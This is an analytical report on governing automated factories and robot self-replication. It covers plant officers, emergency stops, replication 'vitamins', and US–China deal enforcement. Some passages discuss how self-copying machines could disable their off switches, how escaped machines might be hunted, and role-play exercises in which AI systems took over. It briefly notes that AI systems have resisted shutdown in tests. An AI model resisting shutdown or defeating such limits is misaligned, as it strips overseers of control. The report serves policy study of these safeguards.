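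The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) aims to halve the regime's burden on firms and would let them appoint some managers without prior approval. It would also remove from the law the requirement that firms certify each year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. Some firms told the government that they had to make thousands of these assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. An officer who had to approve thousands of decisions could easily come to treat approval as a formality too. The bill reached Parliament in May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

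### What would make the authority real?

An officer first needs the power and the physical means to halt the plant without permission from its owner or its AI. Similarly, international maritime law forbids a ship's owner from preventing the captain from taking a decision that the captain thinks necessary for safety.

The officer's power to stop the plant does little good if the officer is afraid to use it. If each robot does $240,000 of work a year, as Forethought assumes, a plant with 1,000 robots loses about $660,000 for every day it stands still. If an accident would do $500 million of damage, the officer should stop the plant for a day to prevent it whenever the chance of an accident is greater than about one in 760. But an owner whose company is worth only $10 million has much less to lose, and would want the officer to keep the plant running until the chance reached one in 15.

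The officer also needs protection from dismissal. In Delaware, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Data protection officers in Europe, who check how companies use personal information, have more protection. European law forbids companies to dismiss them for doing their job. In Germany, a company that is legally required to have such an officer can dismiss them only for a serious reason, such as gross misconduct. Officers at automated plants could have the same protection, with a regulator deciding whether the reason was good enough.

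Officers need information that does not come from the AI they oversee. At Three Mile Island, a sensor on the valve itself would have shown the operators what was wrong. An automated plant could have separate meters for its power, chemicals and temperatures, and an independent count of the robots that leave it. Officers would also need staff who could inspect the plant in person.

Finally, the law must limit how much one person supervises, or firms will hire figureheads like the island residents who once held 15,000 British directorships between them. The EU limits directors of its significant banks to one executive and two non-executive posts, or four non-executive ones. Limits for nuclear operators are stricter, but regulators loosen them as the machines improve. An ordinary American plant with one reactor needs at least four licensed operators on each shift. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory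 Commission accepted a plan by NuScale, a designer of small reactors, for three people to run up to 12 reactors from one control room.

A limit on plants per officer would encourage owners to build larger plants, so a limit on robots per officer would be better. Suppose the law required one officer on duty for every 1,000 robots. The 80 million robots allowed by the American cap in *AI 2040* would need 80,000 officers on duty at any moment, or about 350,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year. If the cap then rose fourfold, as the scenario allows, a year later the country would need 1.4 million officers. It could not train them that quickly, so the supply of officers would become a tighter limit than the cap.

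### Officers who rely on AI advisers

Officers could not review so many decisions alone, so they would want AI advisers of their own. Suppose one in every thousand of the plant's decisions is a dangerous mistake, or about 526 a year. If an adviser flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the sound decisions, the officer receives about 5,700 warnings a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take under 1,000 hours, which is manageable.

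But fewer than one in ten of the warnings would be real, and an officer who kept finding nothing wrong might start dismissing them. If the officer recognised only 31% of the real ones, the share of the hardest errors that workers caught in Beck and colleagues' study, the plant would still make almost three-quarters of its dangerous mistakes. The adviser might also miss far more than 10% of these mistakes, particularly if it was built on the same model as the AI that runs the plant and failed to notice the same problems. A rule could require an adviser from a different developer, though developers who train on similar data may produce systems with similar faults.

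The law would also have to decide when relying on an adviser excuses a decision-maker. Delaware protects directors who rely on an expert, but the expert must be a person. It also protects reliance on company records, which an AI could write. British regulators have been stricter. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, about £82,000 after a new computer system locked customers out of their accounts. He had accepted a supplier's assurance that the system was ready without checking it properly. When the adviser is an AI, it is difficult to identify the responsible manager because many people may have been involved in choosing and using it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A parliamentary committee has asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior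 managers over AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

Regulators could test whether officers were checking decisions. Airport scanners sometimes insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage to test whether staff notice them. An inspector could similarly add bad decisions to the officer's queue, with a safeguard to keep the plant from carrying them out. The inspector could then allow the plant to expand only while the officer caught most of the planted decisions.

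## Can automated plants be required to have off switches?

European law already requires emergency stops on most industrial machines, and chemical plants have separate systems that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. A rule for automated industry would have to go further, because thousands of plants could be dangerous together even if each one was working properly.

### Emergency stops and safety systems

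ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, covers the red buttons on industrial machines. Pressing the button must override whatever the machine is doing. The button either cuts the power immediately or, if a heavy part could then coast or fall, brakes the machine first. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, which requires a separate action by a person.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires emergency stops on most machines. The exceptions are hand-held tools and machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the danger. When several machines work as one line, the emergency stop must also halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. A human supervisor must be able to stop self-driving machines remotely. The regulation applies generally from January 20, 2027 (Liu, 2026,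 *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must check any safety component whose behaviour changes through machine learning, so a manufacturer cannot certify its own AI safety monitor.

Emergency stops are meant for people who see a danger nearby. An unattended plant may have nobody there to press one, and nobody would think to press one in a factory that was running smoothly but building more robots than its licence allowed.

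Refineries and chemical plants also have independent safety systems, with their own sensors, computers and valves. If the pressure or temperature passes a set limit, the safety system brings the process to a safe state, whatever the main control system is doing. Such a system would work equally well against an AI that ran the plant badly, as long as the AI could not alter it.

Suppose the AI running a plant makes a dangerous mistake once every ten years, and the plant's safety system fails to respond one time in 100. The plant then has an accident once every 1,000 years on average. A country with 1,000 such plants has about one accident a year, and if the number of plants doubles five times, it has about 32 a year.

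Safety systems also need regular testing, since a valve can stick for years without anyone noticing. If 2% of these systems fail unnoticed each year and technicians test them annually, each is out of order about 1% of the time. If technicians tested them only every 25 years, as often as the overstretched inspectors described earlier visit, the figure would be about 21%.

### Why stopping a smelter can wreck it

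An aluminium smelter passes a large current through hundreds of pots of molten material at about 960°C. This current both makes the metal and keeps the pots hot. Smelters can go without power for an hour or so, and some are paid to do so when the grid is short of power. After about four hours, the pots start to freeze. In December 2016, a transmission fault cut power to the Portland smelter in Australia for several hours, and metal solidified in many of its pots. Recovery took months, and governments contributed more than A$200 million to keep the smelter open.

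A planned shutdown goes one pot at a time. Workers siphon out the metal and route the current around the empty pot so that the others stay hot. The cranes and fume extraction have to keep running until the last pot is empty.

In an automated smelter, robots would empty the pots during a shutdown, so a switch that halted every robot at once would leave the pots to freeze. A licence could instead require a fixed shutdown routine on a separate computer, so that the robots could empty the pots independently of the plant's AI. The owner would also need backup power for the whole procedure and a crew who could finish it if the robots failed.

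Sudden stops can endanger the neighbours too. When Hurricane Harvey flooded the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, in 2017, the plant lost the refrigeration that kept its organic peroxides stable. The peroxides caught fire, and officials evacuated everyone within a mile and a half. Before a plant opens, regulators could ask its owner how long each part can safely go without power or cooling, then test the answer.

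### Stopping a whole site

Cutting the power to a site would not stop everything on it. Backup generators would start, and a humanoid robot like the Figure 03 could keep working for up to five hours on its battery. A site's off switch therefore has to shut down the robots directly.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that can copy themselves, cites the rules of BattleBots, a televised robot combat competition. Every robot had to shut off its motors and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. This is safer than relying on a stop command, because a robot that misses the command keeps going.

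The drawback is that anyone with a radio jammer could stop the plant, and so could an ordinary fault. One second is also too short for a robot to put down molten metal, so regulators could allow it a minute.

The AI directing the robots may be in another country. Liu points out that a cloud or AI company can control machines from far away, while the machines affect jobs and safety where they operate. Cutting the connection to that company would stop robots that need constant direction, but not those with enough computing power on board to run without it. The site would need a switch that worked without the AI company's help.

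### Cutting off large users of electricity

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires most new electricity users of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid is close to failing. Some critical industrial users are exempt. The same equipment could cut power to a dangerous automated plant, but the law provides for its use only in a power emergency.

Disconnecting many sites at once could damage the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Demand fell so suddenly that voltages rose, and grid operators had to lower them. A network switch would therefore have to disconnect sites in batches.

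### A halt that binds everyone

American stock exchanges are a better precedent for stopping a whole industry. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, every exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt occurred four times in March 2020.

The halt has to apply everywhere. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, but other exchanges kept trading them, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent. A five-second pause in trading of one important futures contract in Chicago helped prices start to recover. Regulators then introduced single-share halts that bind every exchange.

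Automated industry could have a similar rule. If several plants using the same AI model reported the same dangerous fault, every plant using that model could stop making robots for a week while engineers investigated. Robots already at work could continue unless they were dangerous themselves. If the number of robots doubles every year, a week's halt leaves 1.3% fewer than there would have been, which is a small loss for a chance to find the fault.

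If plants had to shut down once the total number of robots reached a fixed limit, robot makers might rush to build more as the total approached it. China's stock market had a similar problem in January 2016, when the country introduced market-wide trading halts at falls of 5% and 7%. Traders rushed to sell before trading stopped, the market closed early on two days in the first week, and regulators abandoned the system. A shutdown triggered by faults would avoid the rush, but it would give firms a reason to hide faults.

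### California's lost shutdown clause

California nearly required an off switch for AI models themselves. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to promptly cut off customers who used the clusters to train or run such models.

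The clause had two sensible limits. It did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as open-weight models people had already downloaded. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, which would have mattered a great deal if the model ran factories.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold, the whistleblower protections and the requirement to publish safety plans, but dropped the shutdown requirement. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and has no shutdown clause either. Officials might learn through these laws that an AI running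 thousands of plants had become dangerous, but the laws do not guarantee that anyone could turn it off.

### Machines that cannot multiply without people

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argues that machines can be very productive without being able to reproduce on their own. In an example that Freitas and Merkle quote, he notes that a blacksmith can use one set of tools to make another, but the tools cannot multiply without the blacksmith. Engineers could design robot factories that depend on people in the same way.

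One method is to make the factory rely on a part it cannot produce. Freitas and Merkle call such parts vitamins, after the nutrients that animals need but cannot make. They describe a gut bacterium engineered to lack the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacterium dies within 72 hours outside the gut, where it cannot find thymidine.

A vitamin, an ingredient or part that a machine must get from outside to copy itself, can limit reproduction without limiting other work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a design for a molecular-scale machine that needs 30 silicon atoms and 30 tin atoms from outside for each new copy, but needs neither element to make ordinary products from carbon and hydrogen. For robots, the vitamin could be an advanced chip. If chips were withheld, plants could not finish new robots, but existing robots would keep working.

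If a factory makes a share *C* of its parts and people supply the rest, the supplied parts for one whole robot are enough to complete

*A* = 1/(1 − *C*)

robots. When the factory makes 90% of its parts, *A* is 10. If people increase their supply by 5% a year, robot production can grow no faster than that.

A better factory design weakens this limit. Making 96% of the parts raises *A* to 25, and making 99% raises it to 100. If the factory makes everything, there is no limit. A NASA study of a self-copying factory on the Moon aimed for 100%. According to Freitas and Merkle, earlier studies had assumed the factory could make at most 90–96% of its materials. The NASA team reached 100% on paper by designing the factory to do without many rare elements, and included a seven-ton chip plant in the 100-ton factory.

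The team wanted to avoid launching parts from Earth. A factory owner on Earth would have a similar incentive to make a "vitamin" (a part the plant has to get from outside) in-house if it became expensive or officials might withhold it. The law would therefore have to forbid automated plants from making the part. This would be easier to enforce for advanced chips than for gears, because few companies can make the chips.

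### Signals, fuses and counters

Another method is to keep the building instructions out of the machines. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends the instructions one step at a time, so whoever runs it decides how many copies of themselves the machines make. In *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, a personal note, Sitaker (2016) imagines a red emergency stop button on the transmitter.

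The weakness of the broadcast method is that a machine with enough memory could record the instructions and reuse them. Leaving out memory once saved space, but Sitaker notes that a cheap computer now has a gigabyte of it. A robot clever enough to do general factory work might also figure out how to build another robot by examining itself. The method therefore suits simple machines better than general-purpose robots.

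Sitaker also suggests leaving one step to people, such as carrying parts from one machine to the next or fitting a fuse in each finished robot. If a technician took an hour to inspect and activate a robot, 1,000 technicians each working 2,000 hours a year could activate two million robots a year. Robot production could then grow only as fast as the number of technicians. But a robot can fit a fuse too, so people would have to supply something it could not copy, such as a secret code for each robot. The owner could still replace the component that checked the code.

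A third proposal in Sitaker's note is to use two kinds of machine that can build each other but not their own kind. Either kind can build as many of the other as people want, but the population can grow exponentially only if both kinds are building at the same time. Regulators could license the two kinds to separate owners at separate sites. An owner could defeat this by secretly bringing the two together, or by designing one machine that did both jobs.

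Machines could also carry a counter that disables copying after a set number of generations. Freitas and Merkle point out that this works only if the number of copies each machine can make is also limited. If each makes two, there are 2,047 machines after ten generations, including the original. If each makes 100, there are more than a million after three. An expiry date would also slow growth by removing old machines, as long as nobody reset the clock.

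### Could the machines remove the limits?

NASA's study, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, considered what abilities a machine would need to disable its own off switch. The team listed four: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and altering its own hardware. They reached no firm conclusion, but thought a machine lacking any of the four probably could not disable the switch.

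Robots that ran an industrial expansion would probably have all four, since repairing machines and improving designs would require them. Hiding the switch from the robots might not help. The NASA team cites work by Richard Laing showing that a machine could copy itself by inspecting its own structure, so it could find a device that its plans left out. A limit that depends on something outside the machine, such as a chip from a plant run by people, is harder to remove than a counter inside it.

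If some machines did escape, the team suggested building others to hunt them down. It argued that a steadily growing force of hunters could control an exponentially growing population if dismantling was much faster than copying. That is true only if the hunters start early enough. Let *r* be the growth rate of the escaped machines, *p* the number of hunters added each year and *k* the number of machines each hunter dismantles in a year. Starting with no hunters, people can win only if the number of escaped machines is below

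*kp*/*r*².

If the escaped machines double every year, their growth rate *r* is 0.69. With 1,000 hunters added each year, each dismantling one machine a day, the hunters never catch up if there are more than about 760,000 machines when they start.

Freitas and Merkle are more optimistic. They think designers can make the chance of failure as low as they like by combining dozens of safeguards. They would ban any self-copying machine that was not inherently safe, meaning that it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. But they wrote mainly about very small machines, for which designers can choose unusual materials and keep the controls simple. Robots that build factories would use ordinary steel and electricity, and their owners would want them to improve with each generation.

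Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that safe designs also do not prevent someone else from building dangerous ones. They favour banning the most dangerous designs and regulating the rest more lightly, because they think a total ban would fail and hold back research into defences.

### What if nobody can afford to press it?

The NASA team thought that giving up a widely used technology was already difficult or impossible in 1982. It asked whether people could unplug all their computers or the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. An economy that depended on automated factories would have the same problem on a larger scale.

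Suppose automated industry produces 1% of a country's output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. It would produce 24% of output after five years and 91% after ten. Turning it off in the first year would be a nuisance, but turning it off after ten years could leave people without food, medicine and power.

Stopping the production of new robots would be far less disruptive. If a fifth of the robots wore out each year, as in the earlier example, the number would fall by half in about three years, which would give people time to find other ways of supplying essential goods. A halt like this would be too slow in an emergency, but a government could bear the consequences of using it.

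Governments could also keep the stronger switch usable by limiting how much people depend on the plants it shuts down. They could require stocks of food and medicine, and put water and hospital power on separate controls. Regular drills would also help, much as American hospitals test their backup generators every month. If each region shut down its automated plants for one day a year, it would lose at most 0.3% of their yearly output and learn which ones could not stop safely.

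### Switches attract attackers

In 2017 attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called Triton. The system shut the plant down, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake, and investigators then found the malware. Attackers with that kind of access could stop a plant for no reason or, much worse, prevent it from stopping in an emergency. The safety controllers had a physical key to block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

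A switch connected to every plant in a country would be a far more valuable target to attackers than a switch at a single plant. AI systems have sometimes acted in tests to prevent people from shutting them down, so the switch should not depend on the cooperation of the AI it controls. Both problems are reasons to prefer simple local switches with no internet connection, even though shutting down a whole country's plants this way would take longer.

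### Who should hold the switch?

Anyone on site should be able to stop a machine by pressing an emergency stop. The accountable officer should be able to shut down the whole plant, and so should a regulator, in case the officer refuses or cannot be reached. It should be hard, however, for anyone to shut down an entire industry.

A national halt could require several people to agree. Suppose any three of five officials can order one, and each has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these chances are independent, an attacker would have a 0.1% chance of being able to order a halt, compared with 5% if one official holds the switch. The chance that too few officials can be reached to order a halt is 0.9%, compared with 10% with one official. But the chances would not be independent if one president had appointed all five.

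Private companies may also hold off switches. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and found that someone had locked it remotely. A country whose factories depended on a foreign manufacturer would worry that the manufacturer's government could shut the factories down in a trade dispute.

A country's own government might abuse the switch too. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts and elections. A government could similarly switch off factories to punish an owner who supported the opposition or a region that voted against it.

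A law could limit officials' power to order a national halt by requiring them to publish their reasons and ending the halt after 72 hours unless a court renewed it. It could also allow the national switch to stop only the production of new robots. Officials would then need a separate order to shut down each working plant, and its owner could challenge that order in court.

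## Would any of these limits survive competition between firms and states?

Every cap, licence and off switch depends on people willing to enforce it, and they will be less willing if enforcing it helps a competitor.

### Why rivals race

Suppose two equal blocs of countries each decide whether to restrain their automated industry or race ahead. The table scores the results on a made-up scale, where 4 is best.

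| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

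Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can escape the trap only if they are patient, expect to keep dealing and can see what the other does. These conditions are standard game theory and explain why inspection matters so much. Dasdan also argues that AI is far harder to govern than nuclear weapons were, but that ranking deserves little weight because it comes from an index Dasdan devised for a preliminary paper.

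The table leaves out the danger that makes people want limits, which is that a racing bloc could lose control of its machines and leave both blocs with nothing. Let *p* be the chance that this happens to any one racing bloc. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 4(1 − *p*), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once *p* exceeds 25%. If the rival is also racing, and the two risks are independent, racing is worth 2(1 − *p*)² and restraint is worth 1 − *p*, so racing is better until *p* exceeds 50%. Between 25% and 50%, each side would restrain itself if it trusted the other to do the same.

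What leaders believe about the danger could matter as much as inspections. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo says a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but its AI systems probably would under present conditions. If leaders on both sides believed this, neither would want to race. A leader who put the risk at 10% would still face the original dilemma, and might think a rival's warnings were a trick.

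Firms inside one country face the same table of payoffs, but their government can change it. If it fines each racing firm 2 points, racing is worth 2 or 0, depending on what the other firm does, and restraint is worth 3 or 1. Nobody can fine the United States or China in the same way.

### Competition and the removal of people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their economies and governments even if no AI system rebels. Companies and states now serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill those roles more cheaply, a company that keeps people involved in its decisions is slower and more expensive to run than one that doesn't. A state that can tax AI-run industry has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

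Competition can shrink the share of industry under human approval even if nobody wants that outcome. Suppose two robot makers start at the same size. One has people approve each new plant and grows by 50% a year, while the other leaves approval to AI and doubles every year. After five years, the second owns 81% of their combined plants, even though neither company has changed its policy.

One reply is that people can control things they don't run. Most shareholders, for example, never see the inside of their companies. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners can leave daily decisions to them and still change the company's policy or sell the company. Firms that removed people carelessly would also lose business to competitors if their AI systems damaged equipment such as furnaces.

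Human approval would serve a firm's owners, but people who own nothing would have only their votes. Harm to them would hurt a firm's competitive position only if the firm had to pay for it. Even an owner with a perfectly obedient AI would lose ground to competitors by slowing down alone. A law requiring human approval at every firm would remove that pressure within a country, but foreign firms would still gain on domestic ones.

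### How fast could a cheat get ahead?

Suppose one bloc keeps to an agreement and doubles its robots every year, while a rival that starts with the same number breaks it and quadruples them. The rival has twice as many robots after one year and eight times as many after three. Its lead is only 6% if inspectors notice within a month, but 41% if they take six months.

A rival might instead keep its declared industry within the limit and hide a second programme. Let *s* be the hidden programme's size at the start, as a share of the compliant bloc's stock, and let *h* and *c* be how many times a year the hidden and compliant stocks double. The hidden programme catches up after

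log₂(1/*s*) / (*h* − *c*) years.

If industrial capacity that ignores the limit starts at 1% of compliant capacity and quadruples every year while compliant capacity doubles, it catches up in 6.6 years. Starting at 0.1% would add more than three years.

A programme like that would become too large to hide. If the compliant bloc began with a million robots, the hidden programme would begin with 10,000. It would have 640,000 after three years, more than American factories use today, and 100 million by the time it caught up with the bloc.

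The hidden stock could be dangerous much sooner, though, especially if all its robots made weapons. It would reach a tenth of the compliant stock in 3.3 years. If inspectors searched once a year and had an even chance of finding it each time, they would have a one in eight chance of missing it in all three searches. If they searched just as thoroughly every quarter, the chance of missing it in all 13 searches would be about one in 8,000. The real risk would be higher in both cases, because searches aren't fully independent and a hiding place that escapes one is more likely to escape the next.

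Factory inspectors would therefore have months to catch an open breach and perhaps two or three years to find a hidden one. Governments would have to agree on a response within the same time. If inspectors took six months to prove an open breach and governments argued for another six, the violator would already have twice as many robots.

### How *AI 2040* would hold its deal together

The American and Chinese governments in *AI 2040* distrust each other, so its authors tried to design a deal that neither could profitably break.

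The two countries would first trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors expect to find 98.5% of the chips and assume that a cheating government hides the rest. They calculate that a secret project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at under $10 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both estimates concern chips in large buildings, which are much easier to monitor than robots on building sites.

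The companies would also publish their research as they did it, including logs from their research computers, while conversations with customers stayed private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits from auditors, because a company could wait for the auditors to leave or persuade them that dangerous work was harmless. Rival companies would have the expertise to read the logs and a good reason to complain. Publication would also make racing less rewarding, since no company could keep a discovery to itself. Kokotajlo thinks publication is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

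If the deal broke down anyway, each country could destroy the computing power that the other had built under it. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending them a code. In case someone found a way round the codes, America might also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada. Either country could then seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

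The plan aims to make AI safe within about ten years because the deal is not expected to last forever. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. His team puts the chance of adoption at 5–20%, which leaves a 4–17% chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe. The team has also run about ten role-playing exercises that began with the United States and China ready to make a deal. These went better on average than exercises that didn't begin that way. In roughly two of them, however, a new American administration abandoned the restrictions and AI systems took over. In another, the American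 president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Ten games among people interested in the plan are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that elections could threaten a deal as much as secret data centres could.

### Would both countries sign?

China may not need the deal. A critic of the plan, in an exchange with AI Futures Project, puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in robots, batteries, power plants and many other industrial goods. Chinese leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap could ruin them. Some Americans worry instead that the deal would let China catch up in chips and algorithms and then win if the deal collapsed.

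Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own AI companies before it approaches China. It could require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. He tentatively guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%, and argues that it would slow China too, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. That argument does not extend to factories, because China already installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and would have little reason to slow down if America did.

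### When permitted growth makes a breakdown worse

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* sets out Tom Davidson's objection to the Plan A deal, which holds back AI software but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and by 2040 it could take less than a day. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

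The deal's safeguard is the threat to destroy the chips, and Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Under this deal, the same expectation would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If America broke the deal, China could destroy America's new data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race.

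China would also weaken its own position by carrying out the threat. Each country would store as many chips as it had before the deal, safe from destruction. On the plan's figures for 2040, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

Automated industry makes the choice to destroy a rival's data centres harder still. A country that kept its chip plants and robots could quickly rebuild, so its rival would have to destroy those too. By 2040, this could mean destroying most of both economies. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres of any country that broke the deal, without human approval. That might make the threat believable, but it would remove people from perhaps the most important decision anyone could make.

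Kokotajlo replies that destroying computing power is meant to be costly, so governments should do it only to prevent something worse and settle lesser disputes with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that other countries might let America go ahead if they thought its AI was probably safe. They would at least have had several years to study the risk. But his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and in that case nobody would carry out the threat to destroy computing power.

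Davidson would rather stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. If the deal failed, countries would then need time to build chip plants and data centres. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with that version too, though he points out that governments cannot make people forget an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre.

### Does enforcement concentrate power?

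The critic who debated AI Futures Project objects that the plan explains how countries would destroy each other's computers but not how they would try to settle a dispute first. In the scenario, a Chinese company starts research that frightens American regulators, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to ban the research. The critic compares this to a regularly scheduled Cuban missile crisis. Treaties normally give weaker parties some protection by replacing threats with procedures, but any tie-breaking rule that suited America would probably be unacceptable to China.

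AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea. It thinks even a loose arrangement would be safer than the current race. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to make its economy vulnerable to a rival would want to know the rules first.

Surveillance is a more serious problem for ordinary people. According to the critic, inspectors could read almost everything that passes through AI systems. The plan reserves the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips for services guaranteed to keep no record of what users ask, while its ceiling for services without that guarantee is 100 billion, a million times as many. If businesses, journalists and opposition parties all relied on AI, a government that misused this access could watch nearly everyone. AI Futures Project answers that the plan would still work with far more computing power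 for no-record services, and that governments could abuse AI under every other plan except a complete shutdown.

Kokotajlo also denies that the plan creates a global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and published research would let many companies reach the same level, so no president or chief executive would control the only powerful AI. This would protect against a private monopoly, but less well against a government that takes over its own AI companies, a possibility that a reader raised in a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. Kokotajlo suggests that a court or a congressional committee could oversee the president's decisions, but he has not worked out how.

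### Battleships, oil and refrigerants

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a cap on the machines of rival powers. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The navies scrapped dozens of ships and largely kept to these totals for 14 years without inspectors. A battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch, so no country could gain a sudden advantage.

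The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies promptly began competing to build them. Some cruisers also exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Italy's *Gorizia* was more than 1,000 tons over, but the British confirmed this only in 1936, when an explosion forced her into dock at Gibraltar after almost five years in service. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936 and built the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size.

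The oil exporters' group OPEC has had much worse compliance. It introduced production quotas in 1982, and the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that its members exceeded them 96% of the time up to 2009, by about 10% on average. Other members could estimate this overproduction from tanker traffic, but they had no good way to punish it. Saudi Arabia tried to support the price by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day to under 2.5 million by the summer of 1985. It then gave up and raised production, and the price of oil fell by more than half. A country that tried to hold down the world's robot numbers by limiting only its own could similarly expect other countries to keep adding robots.

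The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been far more successful. Its members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it lists as harmful to the ozone layer, including the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Few companies made these chemicals, and the largest could profit by selling substitutes. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, while a fund paid poorer countries to switch.

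Factories in eastern China secretly resumed making CFC-11, a banned gas, after 2012. Scientists reported the extra emissions in 2018 based on air measurements, and traced much of the gas to two provinces the next year. The Chinese government then enforced the ban, and emissions fell.

In both the *Gorizia* and CFC-11 cases, cheating lasted about five years before anyone exposed it. That delay was tolerable for cruisers and refrigerants, but in the same time the hidden robot programme described above would grow from 1% to 32% of the compliant stock.

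The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be worth copying. Countries in a robot agreement could refuse to sell chips or precision gears to countries outside it, though this would only matter while the outsiders needed those parts. Substitutes would be harder to find. Refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, but the only substitute for a robot workforce is people, who cost more.

Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws a sceptical lesson from another environmental treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. He says in *Rules for Robots* that the United States never joined but roughly met its target anyway. He cites a blog post, but the claim is wrong. The target was to average 7% below 1990 emissions from 2008 to 2012, and American emissions were still about 5% above the 1990 level in 2012, even after a recession and a switch from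 coal to gas.

Broughel's broader argument does not depend on that claim. He compares prevention (imposing rules in advance) with resilience (growing richer and dealing with problems as they appear) across eight combinations of how dangerous advanced AI is and how feasible a remedy would be. He makes resilience the default because it is better in four combinations and either could be better in the rest. But in the four where resilience is better, the technology is impossible or harmless, or no remedy would work, and counting combinations doesn't show how likely they are. Broughel accepts that strict rules can make sense when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.

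Kyoto does offer a better reason for scepticism. Canada was far above its target in 2011, so it withdrew, and paid no penalty.

### Where companies and governments stood in late 2026

In 2026, AI companies became more willing to talk about slowing down, but not to slow down alone. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

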